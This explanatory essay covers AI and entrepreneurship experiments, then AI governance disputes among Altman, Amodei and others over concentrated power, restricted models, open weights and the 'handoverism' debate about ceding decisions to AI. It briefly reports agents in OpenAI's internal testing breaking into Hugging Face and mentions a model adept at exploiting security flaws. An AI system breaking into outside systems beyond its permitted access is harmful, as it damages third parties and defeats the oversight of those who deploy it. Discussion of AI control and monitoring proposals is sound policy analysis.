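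On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the businesses' results vary), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. But the adviser made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and about 15% better for those above it. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

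In the 2024 draft, the researchers thought the weaker owners had suffered because they asked for help with harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version published in 2026, concludes instead that the two groups differed in which suggestions they chose to carry out, not in what they asked or what the adviser told them. This explanation is worse for Altman's forecast because a better model can give better answers, but an owner still has to judge which of them suits the business. However, GPT-4 could only advise these owners, whereas an agent in 2026 can do some of the work itself. The experiment doesn't show how they would have fared with one.

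Start-ups did much better in a newer experiment, *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning. All 515 companies got access to frontier models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship. The companies that studied other firms found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, which supports Altman's view that AI can reduce the need for money.

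Both groups had the same tools, so the extra revenue came from knowing where to use AI and doesn't measure the value of AI itself. The companies were also young and ambitious, and some had almost no sales. One went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme with only four customers, and a few firms like that can raise an average a lot. The largest revenue gains went to the top tenth. So in both experiments, founders who were already doing well, or had the potential to, got the most from AI.

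### A business in place of a job

Even a real boom in small businesses might not reassure someone who is afraid of losing a job. Suppose an American accountant loses a job that paid $70,000 a year plus $8,000 towards her health insurance. If she starts her own business, she has to buy the insurance herself and pay the employer's share of payroll tax, roughly $5,000, as well as her own. She needs a profit of about $83,000 to be as well off as before, not counting paid holidays. If her clients leave, she generally can't claim unemployment benefit.

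About a fifth of new American businesses with employees close within a year, and about half close within five. The Next Web noted that nobody has shown how many of the businesses people are now building with AI survive a year, how much they earn or whether their customers keep paying. AI makes failure cheaper, since a founder may have spent only a few weekends and a few hundred dollars before she goes back to looking for work. If the business was her only income, she will also have gone without a salary.

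Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries mostly came from growing companies and didn't appear to take a pay cut when they left. They seem to have started firms because they saw an opportunity, which is encouraging but makes them the wrong people to compare with the accountant. The database covers innovative companies, so it probably wouldn't include a laid-off bookkeeper's one-person practice, and the researchers could trace founders for only about a third of the start-ups in it.

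Duprey suspects that anxiety is behind much of the wider boom, as people who still have jobs but feel insecure build a backup income. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment was 48.0 in October 2026, a level usually associated with recessions, while unemployment was only 4.1%. If he is right, part of the boom comes from the same fear that Altman hopes it will relieve.

In response to Altman's pitch, Axios argued that most people are doers rather than dreamers and that AI opens up new businesses for only a very small percentage of people. Young people may find it especially hard to join that group. The clearest damage to employment so far is among workers in their early twenties, and the founders whom Bena and colleagues studied had often already worked in the occupations most exposed to AI. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in accounting has no clients to bring to a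 new business and no experience of the work she would be asking AI to do.

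## Freedom, safety and who may use the strongest models

When Altman called for "more power and personal freedom", he wanted people to be able to start businesses and also to have a say in how AI changes society. He thought fear was putting that say at risk. His argument to Senra is that people who are terrified of losing control of AI accept limits on who may build or use the strongest models, and that these limits leave the models with a few companies, which end up making decisions for everyone.

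### How fear could leave a few companies in charge

In August, Altman didn't say who wants such an arrangement. He came closer in October, when he described to Politico a belief that such a risky technology belongs with a single company, which would then distribute the benefits. Stanciuc reported that Altman understood this view but called the arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

Few actual proposals go that far. A rule that companies must test their models before selling them would not limit the number of companies, but it could still favour the largest. Anthropic could easily afford a compulsory test costing $50 million, but it would put most start-ups out of business. Safety rules can therefore concentrate an industry even if nobody intends it, and to that extent Altman is right.

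The last part of his argument is weaker. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, but regulators can still ground those planes. Similarly, a few companies could own all the strongest models without deciding everyone's future, if governments were able and willing to overrule them.

Power could also become concentrated without fear of AI. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If so, the company with the best model has an advantage in building the next one, and might increase its lead even without regulation. Altman's account omits this possibility, although OpenAI could benefit from it as much as Anthropic.

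In July, Altman had argued that humanity suffers lasting harm whenever it gives up freedom for security. History doesn't support so general a rule. Countries stop people from flying airliners or dispensing morphine without a licence, and few of their citizens find this oppressive. It is more useful to ask how much freedom a particular restriction takes away and how much danger it removes.

In September 2025 Altman told Tucker Carlson that he worried about concentrated power much less than he used to, and that he had come to expect AI to make everyone who took it up more powerful. By August 2026 concentrated power was one of his two main fears. He may have changed his mind partly because Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. But he also had a better reason, which was that Anthropic had kept its best model from the general public that spring, and a model can't make people more powerful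 if they aren't allowed to use it.

### Anthropic's limits and its account of human control

Anthropic limited access to Mythos because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The same skill can help a bank's engineers repair their software or help a criminal break into it. The argument for a limited release is that engineers who get the model first can fix flaws before criminals exploit them. This argument depends on the limit being temporary, because other developers will eventually build something similar.

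In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He said that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on AI's effects on work, and that these were not enough. Of the three, export controls most directly restrict who can have powerful AI, and they apply to Anthropic's foreign competitors, not Anthropic.

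Amodei (2026) was less of an alarmist than Altman's impression suggests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he told readers to "avoid doomerism". He thought some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language had made a backlash inevitable. He also wrote that both safety advocates and enthusiasts had failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. He had therefore made much of Altman's complaint seven months before Altman did. But he blamed sensational social media accounts, and did not include chief executives who state the risk as a percentage on stage.

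Anthropic's main public document on human oversight is the constitution it published for Claude in January, which describes how the model should behave and why. Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution ties this priority to the current phase of AI development. That is a sensible reason for obedience now, but it leaves open what Anthropic would want from a model whose values it trusted.

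Amodei says that democracies should have the final word, but he is vague about how. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give the technology to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then retreated to "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which he said would take years. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. This is quite different from wanting one lab to hold everything, so if Altman meant Amodei when he described that view to Politico, he was being unfair.

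In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) quotes the CBS exchange and finds the answer inadequate. He points out that Amodei expects joint governance to take years but thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. Anthropic once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to revise a constitution for Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such a technology at all, and he is sure that no public would agree to it.

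The mismatch in timing is a serious problem for Amodei. Lovely's confidence about the vote is harder to justify, since CBS News found in September that most Americans wanted developers to slow down rather than stop. Lovely's objection also applies to OpenAI, because nobody elected Altman either, even though he wants people to "deeply control the future".

### The November quarrel over handing decisions to AI

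In the autumn the argument moved from who should control AI to whether people should control it at all. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On 18 November OpenAI put a version of the lecture on its website, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which Ball noted that the views were his own.

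Critics use the word "handoverism" for accepting that people will permanently lose control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described a builder of AI at a big AI company, which she did not name, who expected people to lose control to a machine that would, with luck, be kind. He told her this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was much better than the one he feared most, "which is that we might all die".

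Altman had described the same bargain to Senra, but with a company in place of the machine. The man was willing to give up everyone's say in the future because he feared extinction, so Altman was right that some people reason this way. But the man seemed resigned and had little to gain, so he fits Altman's description of people who accept a bad bargain out of fear much better than the one of people who use fear to seek power.

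On 25 November Axios connected the idea to Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a "common view" inside the company that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that people ought to drive less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that it may likewise be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI control if it prevents disasters better than any person. An old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

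Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month, he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to humans, and described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

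Amodei replied the same day in an X post of more than 1,000 words, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Denies Wanting to Surrender Human Free Will to AI*, quotes his main argument, which begins with the claim that advocates of autocracy have said for millennia that it makes decisions better and faster than democracy. Amodei doubted they were right, but wrote that even if they were, people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought this argument applied word for word to government by AI. It closely resembles Altman's objection to giving up liberty for safety.

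He opposed giving AI the power to govern, but he did not object to AI taking over some other tasks, and mentioned driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he thought more automation was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. He accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some deployments to limit job losses, and that they might need limits on AI building its own successors, but he did not say where those limits should be.

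His distinction between governing and doing tasks is easy to apply to the cancer drug. It is harder to apply to the economy he imagined in 2024, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered that economy only as a possibility, though, and said the AI's choices could derive from human values. Delegating tasks can also gradually let AI govern without anyone voting for it. Suppose a benefits office lets AI assess each claim because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. After ten years, nobody in the office can explain why one family gets money and another doesn't. The elected minister signs whatever the system recommends, so the AI now decides who receives benefits. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear that within 5 to 20 years, people might no longer understand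 the systems that run finance or politics.

Axios stood by its report, which was more careful than the argument about it. Mills wrote that people at Anthropic favoured handing over "some decision-making power", while the phrase "free will" came from critics who thought this would be a slippery slope. Amodei denied the larger claim. As The Straits Times noted, he did not address his own earlier remarks, nor could his denial settle what his employees believe.

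People who follow Anthropic closely disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the reply matched everything Amodei had said in public, and thought the closest thing to a contrary statement was a 2023 slide that had probably not gone through full corporate approval. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought Amodei's writing could reasonably be read as supporting a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also reported Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This figure is best treated as an impression, and it covers people at many organisations besides Anthropic.

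### Slogans and products

In his post, Amodei accused some rival AI chief executives, without naming them, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control, or said that AI should be just a tool, without doing anything different in their products. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report, he added that every company was releasing models that automate more and more, and that all claimed to understand the risks and have safeguards.

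Altman was an obvious target. Earlier in November he had said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and had reused the phrase "terrible sales pitch" to describe a cure for cancer that took away people's say. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about letting AI govern. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on 22 November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society.

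Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Suleyman's endorsement of this criticism of the industry is not evidence of what people inside Anthropic think.

The criticism is largely fair of OpenAI's products. In September, Altman was pitching Astra to founders as expert staff, and a company that sells AI as staff is automating as much as Anthropic is. The criticism is less fair of OpenAI's policy. Five days after Amodei's post, Altman and Brockman proposed a shared limit on how capable superintelligence may become, which is more specific than a slogan. Amodei's position on AI that builds AI was no more precise than theirs.

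Both sides also had commercial interests at stake. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on the day of the quarrel, a week after they began trading, and Dellinger suggested that rivals might be trying to put investors off the first frontier developer whose shares they could buy. Mills gave another motive, saying that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the public backlash. Altman had made the same complaint in August about talk of extinction and job loss. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had clearly picked up the theme of handing over decisions when he said that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

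Mowshowitz was harsher about the whole industry, arguing that every known way of living with superintelligence ends in a handover, in something worse or in an arrangement that soon collapses, so the only alternative is not to build it. A company can sincerely oppose a handover and still have no plan for avoiding one. Altman recently praised an essay on keeping control by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants trusted AI systems to watch the others and stay ahead of them. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks this will fail on the current path and would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set.

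### Whether wider access spreads power

Altman's alternative to concentrated power is to put AI in more people's hands. How much power this gives them depends on what they receive.

| Who may use the model | Example | What outsiders gain | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Astra 6.1, after Altman halted its release | Nothing directly | Everything |
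| Chosen organisations | Mythos in spring 2026 | Time to repair their systems | Who gets in, and on what terms |
| Paying customers | ChatGPT and Claude | Use of the model | Price, rules, changes and withdrawal |
| Anyone who downloads it | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Private use, and freedom to modify it | Almost nothing |

Paid access helps customers a great deal. A small export business can get legal drafts and translations that only large firms could once afford, which helps it compete with them. But it gains no power over OpenAI, which can raise the price or change the model next month. As more businesses come to depend on one company's model, more of them are in trouble when that company changes its terms. Wider access can therefore spread power among users while increasing the provider's power over all of them.

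Competition limits this. Altman and Brockman wrote in their November post that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power", and the exporter could switch to one of OpenAI's rivals. But in the same post they ask the frontier developers to agree on how capable their models may become. Such an agreement might be necessary for safety, though the largest companies would still be agreeing to limit how they compete. If they also controlled who could join, Altman would have proposed something like the arrangement he warned Senra about.

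Releasing a model's weights goes much further, because the developer can't take them back. OpenAI has done this with two models and Anthropic with none, which gives Altman some grounds to call OpenAI the more open company. But TechRadar exaggerated the difference when it contrasted OpenAI's "liberty-based open models" with Anthropic's closed ones, because OpenAI's strongest models, which matter most for concentration of power, are also closed.

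They have a good safety reason to keep their models closed, as well as a commercial one. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, thieves and hostile governments can too, and nobody can recall it if it later proves more capable than expected. After a sudden advance in AI's ability to attack encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that some new capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. SiliconANGLE had reported in August that Chinese open-weight models already matched the best American ones. Keeping American models closed would protect very little if that were true, but it would delay the danger for a while if Mowshowitz is right about the lead.

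Even open weights don't benefit everyone equally. A very large model needs many chips to run, so governments and companies that already own data centres would benefit most. Ordinary users would benefit indirectly, because several firms could offer the same model and no single firm could cut them off.

The sharpest inequality comes from models that nobody outside the company can use. Castro, citing Axios, wrote that more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI described employees asking whether some internal models could ever be released safely. Withholding a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but the developer may still use it to write code and build a successor.

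### Whom a restriction protects

This suggests we can judge a restriction without knowing anyone's motives, by giving its expiry date as much weight as its stated purpose. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software that take four months to repair. Giving only the hospitals' software suppliers access during those months protects patients. If the developer still refuses to sell the model to anyone else three years later, when similar models are common, the restriction mostly protects the developer's position.

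It also matters whether the company restricts itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of OpenAI's internal testing, so no limit on public access would have prevented the breach. When OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that fell short of its security requirements, it lost research time and gained no advantage over its customers. A company that keeps a model from the public but uses it freely for its own research addresses misuse by outsiders but leaves the risk of losing control largely unchanged.

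By these standards the Mythos restriction began well, because Anthropic named a specific danger. The restriction may also have been good publicity, as Altman charged in April, but it could still protect the public. Whether it stays justified depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as how quickly organisations fix their software and what Anthropic does with its best models in the meantime.

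A regulator could check them, so it matters whether Altman would accept one. He asked the Senate for licences in 2023 and backed the employees' request for government help in July 2026, so TechRadar's statement that he opposes government regulation doesn't fit his record. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could make decisions "people no longer understand or control", and argued for international oversight, as Castro reported. He does oppose some regulation, and at times this has included the kind he once requested.

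Amodei supports regulation, but with reservations. He wrote in June that it is usually for the best that governments don't use their powers too hastily, and in his latest essay he set out five things that AI legislation should include. Both men now want binding rules for the most capable models. Altman would accept more ordinary misuse in return for open access, and he looks first to an agreement among developers. Amodei puts more hope in elected governments acting together, which he expects to take years. Under either plan, the companies would keep deciding who may use their strongest models until someone else could overrule them.
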